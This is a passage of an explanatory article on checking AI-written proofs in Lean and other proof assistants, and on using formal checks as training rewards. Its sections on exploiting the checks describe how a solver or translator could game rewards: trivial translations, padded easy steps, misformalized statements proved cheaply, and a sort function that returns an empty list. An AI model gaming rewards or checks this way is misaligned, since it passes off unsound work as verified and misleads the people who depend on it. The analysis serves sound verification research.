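Models can also review whole statements. *FormalRx* (2026), which classifies translation errors, has one category for truncated arithmetic and another for expressions used outside their domain. It notes that truncated subtraction is particularly easy to overlook inside an absolute value, where readers expect the order of the numbers not to matter. The reviewer in *Seed-Prover 1.5* checks for zero denominators, infinite sums and natural-number subtraction. Its prompt defines a junk-value failure as a theorem that is true in standard mathematics but false in Lean. That definition covers the problem about 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ, but not "some real x has 1/x = 0", which is false in standard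 mathematics and true in Lean.

Test lemmas check a definition by proving simple facts about it. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 of them, more than a quarter of its statements. They work well when someone thinks to test the boundary cases, and Lean can often prove them automatically. DeepMind also runs AlphaProof on the collection to look for proofs and disproofs. People inspect the results, most of which expose faulty statements. This could catch an unintended proof like the one for Problem 480, but someone still has to read each proof to see whether it settles the intended question.

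The weakened lemma about dimensions would pass many of these checks because it is true, its assumptions are consistent, and its one comparison of dimensions corresponds to one in the original text. *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* concludes that a reviewer needs to know the junk value of every function in a statement. Mathlib's documentation gives these values, and in Voss's thread Alex Meiburg proposed a test file that would collect many of them.

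A companion theorem can help with theorems about integrals, which Mathlib sets to 0 when they don't exist. Mathlib's rule for changing variables doesn't require the function to be integrable, so Boldt was concerned that it might equate an integral that doesn't exist with one that exists and equals 0. Sébastien Gouëzel replied that the preceding theorem in Mathlib rules this out by showing that either both integrals exist or neither does.

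### Isabelle and systems that require a proof

Isabelle also sets x/0 to 0, but it leaves some other undefined values unspecified. Paulson explains that the limit of a divergent sequence is an arbitrary number about which almost nothing is known. A prover therefore can't show that such a limit is 0, but it can still prove the unintended statement that the sequences 1, 2, 3, … and 1, 4, 9, … have equal limits. Isabelle defines a limit as "the number to which the sequence converges". No number fits this description for either sequence, so the two descriptions are equivalent, and Isabelle treats equivalent descriptions as the same.

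Other systems make users prove that an expression is defined. AUTOMATH, a pioneering proof checker, had a form of division that required a proof that the denominator was nonzero. Agda requires one too, but first tries to find it automatically (Mulligan 2015, *Adventures in Formalization 4*). PVS lets users restrict a function to nonzero denominators, then generates conditions that they have to prove, including conditions for theorem statements. In IMPS's logic, an expression can be undefined, and an undefined expression doesn't equal itself. Paulson suggests that such logics never caught on because they constantly draw attention to a problem that seldom arises.

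Subtraction could instead return either a number or a special "no value" result. Lean has a function like this, but *Some Junk Theorems in Lean* shows that it also leads to an odd theorem. Mathlib represents "no value" the same way as infinity in the extended natural numbers, so Lean can prove that 2 − 3, with this form of subtraction, equals infinity.

If division required a proof that the denominator is nonzero, the claim that some real x has 1/x = 0 would not compile until the translator supplied that proof, so checking that statements compile would be enough to catch the mistake. But a translation model that learns to produce statements that compile might add x ≠ 0 as an assumption, which would leave the claim as trivial to prove as before.

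## OpenAI's October 2026 papers and the Riemann hypothesis: accepting AI-written research proofs

Errors in formal statements matter most when an AI system proves something new. A competition problem has a known answer, so people can recognize a proof that is too easy. For an open problem, mathematicians have to decide whether to believe the result from the Lean files alone, sometimes without an explanation they can follow. On November 12, 2026, Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about such files on the Xena blog. In short, they are:

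1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem it is meant to express?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

Buzzard wrote these questions mainly in response to a large release by OpenAI. Nine days later, the Lean and Mathlib communities used them to certify a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### The 722 papers

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers produced by its models. The models worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to the mathematician Benjamin Friedman's essay *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). Lean code came with 290 of the theorems. Three papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

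Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13 percent, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive result but not the conjecture. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorems. It seemed to Buzzard that OpenAI published before some of the formalizations were complete.

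Compiling the code or running Comparator would not reveal this problem, because the proof of the corollary may be valid. Someone has to compare the Lean statement with the paper, and the other 252 theorems need the same check, since a Lean statement can resemble the main theorem and still differ from it. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of OpenAI's papers diverge from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways. Buzzard has no reason to expect the untested papers to fail, but for many of them nobody has yet answered all four questions.

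The mathematician Timothy Chow anticipated this difficulty in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a forum discussion that Rute (2025) started about nine months before the release. Chow argued that a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture is easier to assess than a Lean proof of a theorem in a preprint. Many experts can study the statement of a famous conjecture, and they need to do it only once. Each preprint has its own statement, and an average referee may not know Lean well enough to check it.

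OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, avoided this problem. It proved that solutions with an external force can break down in finite time, which establishes two of the four alternatives in the official statement of the Millennium Prize problem. Its Lean statement came from DeepMind's *Formal Conjectures* collection, with changes only to technical details such as imports and notation. The statement existed before the proof, so nobody could have adapted it to fit what the AI could prove. Statements in the same collection also helped confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution of the Hopf problem.

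Avigad and colleagues describe the ordinary-language proof for Navier–Stokes as mostly incomprehensible but have little doubt that the result is correct. Friedman also believes results verified in Lean, but he considers this an appeal to authority, because a mathematician who has not studied a proof does not personally know that it is right. The two positions are compatible, since Lean can justify confidence in a theorem without helping anyone understand why it is true.

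### Statements that need thousands of lines of definitions

The first question is hardest to answer when Mathlib lacks definitions that a theorem needs, as with the Hodge conjecture. Its proposed Lean statement, mentioned in the first section, uses more than 10,000 lines of new code, including a definition of the cycle class map.

Another example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Most of these belong to infinite families, but 26, called sporadic groups, do not. In October, the company Axiom Math announced a Lean proof of the classification. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the relevant definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked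 those groups carefully.

Buzzard considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one sporadic group accidentally described a different group, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. A valid proof does not rule out mistakes that make the theorem easier to prove, however. If one entry on the list were so broad that every simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be trivial and the proof would still pass. The Hodge conjecture has no proof, so this kind of evidence is not available for its statement.

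### Erdős problems that were easier than intended

Short statements also go wrong, sometimes because the English version is faulty. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of which have Lean versions in *Formal Conjectures*. Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that

a! · b! divides n! · (a + b − n)!,

where a and b are both larger than εn, and a + b exceeds n by more than C log n. The original wording set no upper limit on a + b. This allows an easy solution with n = 1, a = k and b = k + 1, where k is any positive whole number larger than ε. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so C no longer matters. The division gives (2k)! / (k! · (k + 1)!), which is a Catalan number and therefore always whole. The corrected version also requires a + b to be less than n + C′ log n, for any C′ larger than C, and considers only small ε. With n = 1, that would require 2k + 1 to be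 less than 1.

In January 2026, Problem 728 became the first Erdős problem recognized as solved autonomously by an AI system with no earlier solution in the literature, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Harmonic's prover, Aristotle, on January 4. Two days later, Aristotle produced a second proof, building on a response from GPT-5.2 Pro. The proof was in Lean, so the paper explains it in ordinary mathematics.

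Problem 918 concerns coloring the vertices of an infinite graph so that vertices joined by an edge get different colors. It asks whether a certain kind of graph exists in which every subgraph of a given size needs at most ℵ₀ colors, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinite number. One of the original papers says "at most ℵ₀" in symbols, while another requires exactly ℵ₀. With exactly ℵ₀, the answer is trivially no, because removing all the edges from a subgraph leaves one that needs a single color. An internal draft of the Lean statement did not allow edges to be removed, but AlphaProof found a trivial solution to that version too.

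A faulty statement does not always invalidate the result. The Lean version of Problem 124 contained an unintended assumption, but Aristotle's proof did not use it, so deleting the assumption leaves a proof of the intended theorem.

An accurate Lean statement may cover only part of a problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) examined the nine Erdős statements that DeepMind's agent had resolved (see the section on AlphaProof). The statements came from seven problems, four of which were unambiguously solved. A fifth depended on the meaning of "density". The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and a third reading remains open. The other two problems remain open because the agent settled only two of the three parts of one and a variant of the other.

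### Compiling 13 million lines

The second question, whether the code compiles, is usually easy to answer, but AI-written proofs can be enormous. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI agents had written in 11 days. The company had asked Buzzard to examine it. He put the files in a sandbox and quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

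On that machine, the 13.4 million lines took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that they also passed Comparator. The new proof covers only prime exponents of at least 17, but earlier Lean work had covered the smaller odd primes.

Mathematicians had little doubt that Fermat's Last Theorem was true before Anthropic's proof. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof, so the same checks had to establish whether the hypothesis was true.

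### Checking the Riemann hypothesis proof

Levent Alpöge released the AI-written proof on November 20, 2026, as a Lean library of 17 million lines. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof as correct and answered yes to all four of Buzzard's questions.

**The statement.** Alpöge's library proves the version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. An equivalent way to write it is:

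```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, s ≠ 1 → (∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) →
    riemannZeta s = 0 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

This means that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, then the real part of s is 1/2, unless s is 1 or one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The real part of s is a real number, so `1 / 2` is also a real number and does not round down to 0. The natural number n can be 0, so the formula uses n + 1 to start the list at −2.

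Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined this statement before the proof existed. In Rute's December 2025 discussion, Elliot Glazer already considered it thoroughly scrutinized. The statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, so nobody had to read thousands of lines of new definitions to understand what Alpöge had proved.

Dozens of people compiled the library without errors and exported the same file from it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the checks with Claude Code and published the results as they came in. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the library has 175,187 modules and that its five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of these theorems extends the hypothesis to a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

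Sutherland also compared the compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official copies. If someone had altered Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, the familiar statement could have meant something else.

Community members wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar function in con-leche, a newer checker, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

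**The proof.** The kernels checked an inert export, a text file of about 62 gigabytes that contains the definitions and proofs but cannot run any code. Sutherland's results at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release were:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| Replay the compiled modules through Lean's kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 |
| nanoda on the export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s with 80 threads | 19:05 |
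| con-leche on the export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s with 64 threads | 21:19 |
| con-leche's comparison of statements | All five theorems match | 21:19 |
| lean4lean on the compiled modules | All accepted, five only after a higher step limit | About 21:55 |
| Lean's kernel on the export | No verdict yet | Still running |
| Comparator, including its kernel checks | Statements and axioms passed | Still running |

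Lean's own kernel was slower on the export because it uses only one thread. By the next day, the communities had reported that it and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, had also accepted the export.

Anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space can repeat Comparator's check without compiling the library. Con-leche needs about half as much memory.

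### Kernels with a proof of correctness

Using several kernels does not guarantee that one will catch a bad proof. Paulson stressed that in the Collatz case, nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel. Afterward, the Lean developer Joachim Breitner wanted a verified kernel, one mathematically proven never to accept a false theorem.

Breitner's approach is to interpret Lean's logic in set theory. Each type represents a set, and each term of that type represents a member of the set. The proposition `False` represents the empty set, so a proof of `False` would have to represent a member of a set with no members. If everything a kernel accepts has such an interpretation, the kernel can never accept a proof of `False`.

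Breitner began on July 30 by asking Claude to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory as it ran. After a few weeks it could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow for practical use. Con-leche avoids this work because its correctness proof covers every possible input in advance. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision.

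De Moura reports that con-leche executes 31 percent fewer instructions than Lean's official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads. The paper *Lean4Lean* reports that lean4lean, an earlier kernel written in Lean, ran 20 to 50 percent slower than the official one.

The guarantee still assumes that the set theory used in the proof is consistent. Some outside assumption is unavoidable, since Gödel showed that a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. The guarantee also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the correctness proof, so a bug in the kernel could in principle have hidden a mistake in that proof.

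A bug in Lean's compiler or in the code that handles large numbers could also make the program go wrong when it runs. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program called con-ron. A tool called Aeneas then helped to prove in Lean that con-ron follows con-leche's checking algorithm. To get a false proof past both kernels, a compiler bug would now have to affect Lean and Rust in the same way.

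The first attempt to check the Riemann proof with the two kernels failed because the versions that came with Lean 4.36.0 did not support one of the proof's inductive types. They returned no verdict. Sutherland then used a newer version of con-leche, which accepted the proof, and the communities' certificate the next day listed con-ron among the successful checkers. Returning no verdict on an unsupported proof is safe, but a training program has to distinguish that result from a rejection. Otherwise, a model would receive no reward for a correct proof that its checker does not support.

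### Which checks a training program can afford

The Riemann proof received far more scrutiny than any proof written during training. But most of that scrutiny was automatic, and training proofs are much smaller. The checks differ mainly in whether they must run for every proof or only once per statement.

| Check | When to run it | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Compile the proof in a sandbox and look for `sorry` | Every sampled proof | Lean |
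| List the axioms and compare the theorem with the trusted statement | Every proof that compiles | SafeVerify or Comparator |
| Run the new theorems through the kernel again | Every proof that compiles | lean4checker, SafeVerify or Comparator |
| Check the proof and its libraries with several kernels | Accepted proofs in batches, and any important result | nanoda, con-leche and con-ron |
| Read the statement and the definitions it uses | Once per statement, and again after any change | A person who knows Lean and the subject |
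| Decide whether a result settles the intended problem | Once per important result | An expert in the subject |

The first three checks take little enough compute to use throughout training, as long as the third does not recheck Mathlib each time. According to the Lean manual, lean4checker can examine selected modules and assume that trusted libraries are correct.

Rechecking the libraries for every proof would take a lot of compute. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 sampled 8,192 proofs in each round of training. If con-leche rechecked all of Mathlib for each one, at 100 seconds per check on eight threads, a round would take about 1,800 thread-hours. External kernels do not yet support incremental checking, which de Moura lists among the features Lean's developers are working on. Until then, a training team could export a round's accepted proofs together, so that the kernel checks Mathlib once for the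 whole batch. If the kernel rejected the batch, the team would have to find the faulty proof by checking smaller groups.

There is no comparable shortcut for reading statements. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million statements. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 650 years to read them all at one minute each, and difficult statements take longer.

Human review is practical for smaller collections. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 open conjectures based on Erdős problems. Bloom, who runs the website that collects these problems, selected the conjectures and reviewed each machine-translated statement. Comparator then checks every submission, however many models attempt the problems. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 percent of the conjectures with a budget of $300 per problem, while the other four AI systems solved none. On the Lean project's leaderboard, people also review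 new problems and Comparator checks the solutions.

Reviewing a theorem's statement is especially useful in reinforcement learning because a model attempts the same theorem many times. One careful reading of the statement is enough for all 32 proofs in a group and for every later round that uses the theorem.

Human reviewers check every addition to *Formal Conjectures*, but a later audit of 100 statements found at least 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as the originals, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, so a model could receive full reward for proving less than the original theorem.

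Training teams can reduce the reading by choosing problems with simple statements. *OEIS Open* (2026) uses 492 machine-translated conjectures about sequences of integers. They are relatively unlikely to be misformalized because they mostly involve integers and elementary operations instead of long chains of definitions. But a model trained only on such problems would get little practice with more abstract mathematics.

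For larger collections, people can focus on checking the statements that models prove. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* inspect every reported solution to an open problem before they count it as solved. A training team could do the same when a model suddenly finds a very short proof of a theorem it had failed to prove for many rounds. The proof may be a real discovery or may exploit a mistake in the statement, and the team should find out which before training on it.

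## Safe and FoVer: checking natural-language reasoning with proof assistants

Outside formal mathematics, most language models reason in ordinary English, and developers often reward them only for the right final answer. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles with this kind of reward. On hard puzzles, the model gave the right answer 91 percent of the time, but it combined a right answer with sound reasoning only 22 percent of the time, as judged by a second model. In one puzzle, the trained model concluded that a character named Alvaro had overcome a challenge because he faced adversity and either stayed motivated or pursued his goals. This conclusion is plausible but doesn't follow from the puzzle.

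A proof assistant could catch such a step if someone first turned it into a formal claim. Kim and Yun could use Lean's result for each tactic directly because their proofs were already in Lean. For English solutions, a language model has to translate each step into a theorem, and a prover then tries to prove it. Researchers can use the outcome to label the step, choose between solutions or compute a reward.

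### An early version with Isabelle

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) tried a version of this with Isabelle. For each problem, Google's Minerva model wrote 64 solutions in English. A language model then turned the problem and each proposed answer into a formal statement, for example that a herd of camels and dromedaries with 180 heads and 304 humps contains 56 dromedaries. It also turned each solution into a proof outline, and Isabelle's automatic tools filled in the details. The system chose the most common answer among the solutions that passed.

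On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, plain majority voting gave the right answer 67.2 percent of the time. Voting only among verified solutions raised this to 71.4 percent with Minerva as the translator and to 79.4 percent when GPT-3.5 translated the statements.

Most of the benefit came from checking the answer rather than the reasoning. Without an outline, a solution with the right answer is as likely to pass with bad reasoning as with good reasoning. When the researchers removed the outlines and had Isabelle's tools try to prove each statement directly, the score fell from 31.9 to 29.2 percent on number theory and by about one percentage point on two sets of algebra problems.

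### Safe: a Lean theorem for every step

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, check the steps one at a time in Lean 4:

1. A language model splits a solution into steps.
2. GPT-4o reads the problem and the steps so far, then writes a Lean theorem that would justify the latest step. It can skip steps that need no check, such as a summary, but it must translate every calculation. It has up to three attempts to produce a theorem that Lean can parse.
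3. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 makes up to 16 attempts to prove the theorem.
4. A very small neural network reads the sequence of outcomes and estimates whether the final answer is right.

One of the problems asks for the original price of a shirt that costs $14.40 after a 60 percent discount. For the step "the original price of the shirt was $36", the system produced this theorem and proof:

```
theorem test (sale_price original_price : ℝ)
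    (h₀ : sale_price = 14.40)
    (h₁ : sale_price = 0.4 * original_price) :
    original_price = 36 := by
  rw [h₀] at h₁
  ring_nf at h₁
  linarith
```

Safe takes a weighted product of the network's score and the score from a process reward model, a language model trained to rate the steps of a solution. It then picks the highest-scoring of five solutions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, for each of the four models that wrote the solutions.

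| Method | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o | DeepSeekMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single solution | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Most common of five answers | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Lean outcomes alone | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best process reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of learned reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
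| At least one of five correct | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The Lean outcomes are surprisingly informative, given that the small network never sees the text of the solution. But adding a second learned reward model to the first helps nearly as much as adding Lean. Safe beats the best pair of reward models by less than a point, or at most about four problems, for three of the four models, and by 2.3 points for DeepSeekMath. Safe also needs roughly four to eight times as many model calls as a process reward model.

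### Proved, refuted or undecided

An attempt to check a translated step can end in three ways. The prover may prove the claim, refute it, or do neither within its budget, which leaves the step undecided. Safe never attempts a refutation, so a wrong step and a correct step that is too hard for the prover look the same. While building a dataset from 500 problems, Liu and colleagues recorded these outcomes for 43,652 steps:

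| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translated and proved | 25,017 | 57% |
| Translated but not proved | 5,792 | 13% |
| No valid Lean theorem, or no check needed | 12,843 | 29% |

A failed proof is weak evidence of an error. Of the steps the prover failed to prove, 40 percent came from solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 57 percent of the proved steps. A proof is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the prover checks a translation of the step, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, rated 19 percent of the translations as poor matches. If that rate also holds for the proved steps, fewer than half of all steps have both a proof and a faithful translation.

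Refutations would help, but they also depend on the translation. For example, in a problem where x is positive, a solution can correctly go from x² = 4 to x = 2. If the translator omits the assumption that x is positive, the prover can refute this correct step with x = −2.

Proved steps are the largest group in Safe, but undecided steps still leave gaps in most solutions because a long solution has many chances to contain one. If a system can translate and decide 80 percent of steps, and the steps are independent, it fully covers only 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent, of ten-step solutions. Other rates give:

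| Steps decided | 5-step solutions covered | 10-step | 20-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 6% | 0.4% | Almost none |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The first row counts all of Safe's untranslated steps as gaps, which understates coverage because some of them needed no check. If none of them needed one, coverage would be 87 percent per step and 24 percent for ten steps. Steps in the same solution are also not independent, since easy problems tend to have many provable steps and hard ones few. The true share of fully covered solutions is therefore probably higher than the formula gives, but most of those solutions will be to easy problems. A reward that required every step to pass would then teach a model little about hard problems. Safe avoids this by turning the outcomes into a score instead of rejecting any solution with a gap.

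### FoVer: learning from formal mistakes

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present FoVer, which has models write solutions directly in a formal language rather than translating English steps. They label the formal steps automatically and train a process reward model on the labels. They expect a model that learns to find mistakes in formal solutions to find them in English ones too.

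Half of the 40,000 labeled steps come from logic problems. Z3, an automatic solver, determines whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Suppose the premises are A, "A implies B" and "B implies C", and a solution derives C from B and "A implies B". Z3 finds that these two can be true while C is false, so the step is wrong. C does follow from the premises, but the solution should have cited "B implies C" instead of "A implies B". Z3 can decide every step in problems like these.

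The other half come from Isabelle proofs about grade-school word problems. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the researchers run it once per step with `sorry` in place of every other proof. This assumes that the other steps are correct. If an earlier step contradicts the problem's assumptions, Isabelle may be able to prove any later claim, and a wrong step then gets the label "correct". A true claim can also get the label "incorrect" if the model chose a tactic that cannot prove it.

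Faulty translations of the word problems do little harm here. In one printed example, the formal problem computes a man's age in 2010 by adding 2010 − 2022 + 2005 to his current age, which makes no sense. The last step replaces that sum with 83, and Isabelle still correctly labels the step as wrong. The process reward model is trained on the same formal problem, so the label it learns from is correct.

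Z3 labels all the logic data in less than ten minutes, and Isabelle takes about three seconds per step. The usual automatic method is slower and noisier. It has a language model continue the solution from each step several times and counts how often the continuations reach the right answer.

Training made the models better at spotting errors in reasoning written in English. The researchers tested them on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions whose steps people had labeled, and measured how often a model scored a random correct step above a random wrong one. This rate rose from 67 to 77 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and from 76 to 86 percent for Qwen 2.5 7B.

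The gain in correct answers was much smaller. When the models chose the best of seven solutions, the average over four math benchmarks rose from 53.0 to 54.7 percent for Llama and from 64.8 to 66.2 percent for Qwen. Llama's score on MATH, one of the four, fell slightly. The trained models can also be too strict. One lowered its score for a step from 1.00 to 0.68 because the step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, although the rounding did not affect the answer.

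### Step verdicts as a reward

Neither Safe nor FoVer trained a solver. Liu and colleagues suggest that Safe could supply rewards but identify the amount of computation it needs as an obstacle. FoVer's model is fast enough, but it is a learned judge that a solver could exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues more generally that process reward models bring back the opacity and room for gaming that verified rewards had removed. *VeriGate* (2026) reduces the risk by using step scores only when every attempt in a group gets zero from the ordinary verifier, though a systematic bias in the scores can still affect those updates.

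PRoSFI, a method by Chen, Zhou and Zhang, uses formal checks of reasoning steps to set the reward. The model first reasons in English, then lists its steps, each with a conclusion in logical notation and the premises or earlier steps it relies on. Lean or an automatic solver checks whether each conclusion follows. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and 0 otherwise.

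This reward still provides a training signal after the model has learned to get the answers right. Suppose all eight solutions in a GRPO group have the right answer but only two pass every check. An answer-only reward would give all eight an advantage of zero. With PRoSFI, the mean reward is 0.475 and the standard deviation is 0.303, so the two verified solutions get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

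| Reward | Right answers, hard puzzles | Right and sound | Right answers, extra-hard puzzles | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Complete Lean proof alongside the reasoning | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

The soundness figures are based on judgments by a language model, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers checked 20 of these judgments by hand and mostly agreed with them, but found the model slightly too strict. Five of the ten PRoSFI solutions in that sample contained an invalid deduction. Ten solutions are too few to estimate a rate, but the reward clearly does not eliminate bad reasoning.

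The puzzles also avoid the hardest part of the problem because they come with formal versions of every premise and possible answer, so the model has to formalize only its own intermediate conclusions. Ordinary math problems rarely come with formal versions.

### How a solver could exploit the checks

A translation can look faithful and still miss an error in the solution. Suppose a solver misreads the shirt problem and takes the sale price to be 60 percent of the original, which gives $24. A translator that follows the solution will write `sale_price = 0.6 * original_price` as an assumption, and Lean will prove that the original price is 24. The calculation is correct, but the assumption is wrong, and Lean doesn't check it against the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that translators sometimes changed a formula to make a statement true. They filtered out statements with contradictory assumptions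 and used a model to reject unfaithful ones, but they kept a solution if any of ten translations passed, so one bad translation was enough to keep a wrong solution.

Training the translator together with the solver would make this worse. If both are rewarded when the prover succeeds, the easiest policy for the translator is to turn every step into something trivial, such as 36 = 36. The solver would then be rewarded even when its reasoning is bad. Freezing the translator stops it from learning this policy, but the solver can still learn phrasings that the frozen translator tends to mistranslate.

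In PRoSFI, one model writes both the reasoning and the formal steps. It cannot change the premises or the final claim, so a solution that passes contains a valid derivation of the right answer. The English reasoning may still differ from that derivation, and Chen and colleagues note that the formal steps may not cover all of it. In their experiment with complete Lean proofs, the few proofs that compiled usually consisted of one call to a general tactic such as `simp`, with little connection to the reasoning above them.

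A solver can also learn to write mainly steps that are easy to formalize. If the reward were the share of steps proved, a four-step solution with one unprovable step would score 75 percent. Adding 16 steps of trivial arithmetic would raise the score to 95 percent without fixing the unprovable step. Requiring every step to pass prevents this, but it encourages the solver to omit the difficult step. PRoSFI limits such omissions by requiring each conclusion to rely on fewer than five premises or earlier steps, so the model cannot jump from a long list of premises to the answer.

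On a mixed set of problems, such a reward would also favor subjects that are easy to formalize. Liu and colleagues expect geometry and combinatorics to be difficult in Lean, and only 3 percent of the steps they translated were about geometry. A solver trained with this reward would get little credit for good geometric reasoning.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a verifier without formal proof

In November 2025, DeepSeek took the opposite approach in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), training a language model to grade English proofs and using its grades as the reward for another model that writes them. Mathematicians first graded sample proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grading model's reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its grade and theirs.

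The verifier could still earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right grade while reporting flaws that didn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the grade, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that model's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. In the last two rounds of training, repeated checks by these models replaced human grading entirely.

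The model that writes the proof also grades it. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A fundamentally flawed proof earns 0 if the model rates it complete and up to 0.24 if the model correctly rates it 0.

For the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping earlier if one passed 64 separate checks. It solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians, rather than the verifier, graded the final proofs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover also solved five of the six Olympiad problems, with proofs in Lean.

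Repeated checks work well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each check had an independent 10 percent chance of finding a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 0.1 percent of the time. But if the verifier never detects a certain kind of error, 64 checks are no better than one. In these experiments the same model wrote and checked the proofs, so the proofs are more likely to contain errors that the verifier can't detect. Training could then reward such errors repeatedly, and the verifier's labels would not reveal them.

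| Approach | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| *Don't Trust* | Wrong answers to problems that Isabelle can express | Bad reasoning that leads to a right answer |
| Safe | Faulty calculations and algebra within a step | Misread problems and steps that Lean cannot easily express |
| FoVer | Errors that resemble those in formal logic and arithmetic | Errors that its model does not recognize in English |
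| PRoSFI | Gaps between the given premises and the answer | English reasoning that differs from the formal steps |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Missing cases and vague arguments in any area of mathematics | Flaws that the model consistently overlooks |

Shao and colleagues hope to combine informal reasoning with formal guarantees. One way would be to have Lean check calculations and short deductions, and a trained verifier check the rest of the argument. In Zulip Chat Archive's *DeepSeekMath_V2* (2025), a forum user relays a warning from an AlphaGeometry developer that writing Lean distracts a model from finding the solution, because Lean requires many details that don't matter to the idea of the proof. The user suggests giving the Lean work to a separate model. Safe already works this way, and in training the separation would also let developers reward the translator for faithfulness alone.

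## lean-zip and trained program verifiers: rewards for proving code correct

A program is already written in a formal language, so a proof assistant can check claims about it without anyone translating English reasoning. Someone still has to write a specification, which states what the program should do, and a proof of correctness shows only that the code satisfies that specification.

### Specification, code and proof

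Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so a function and a theorem about it can share a file. Suppose the task is to sort a list of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in order. Lean accepts this solution:

```
def mySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem mySort_sorted (l : List Nat) :
    (mySort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

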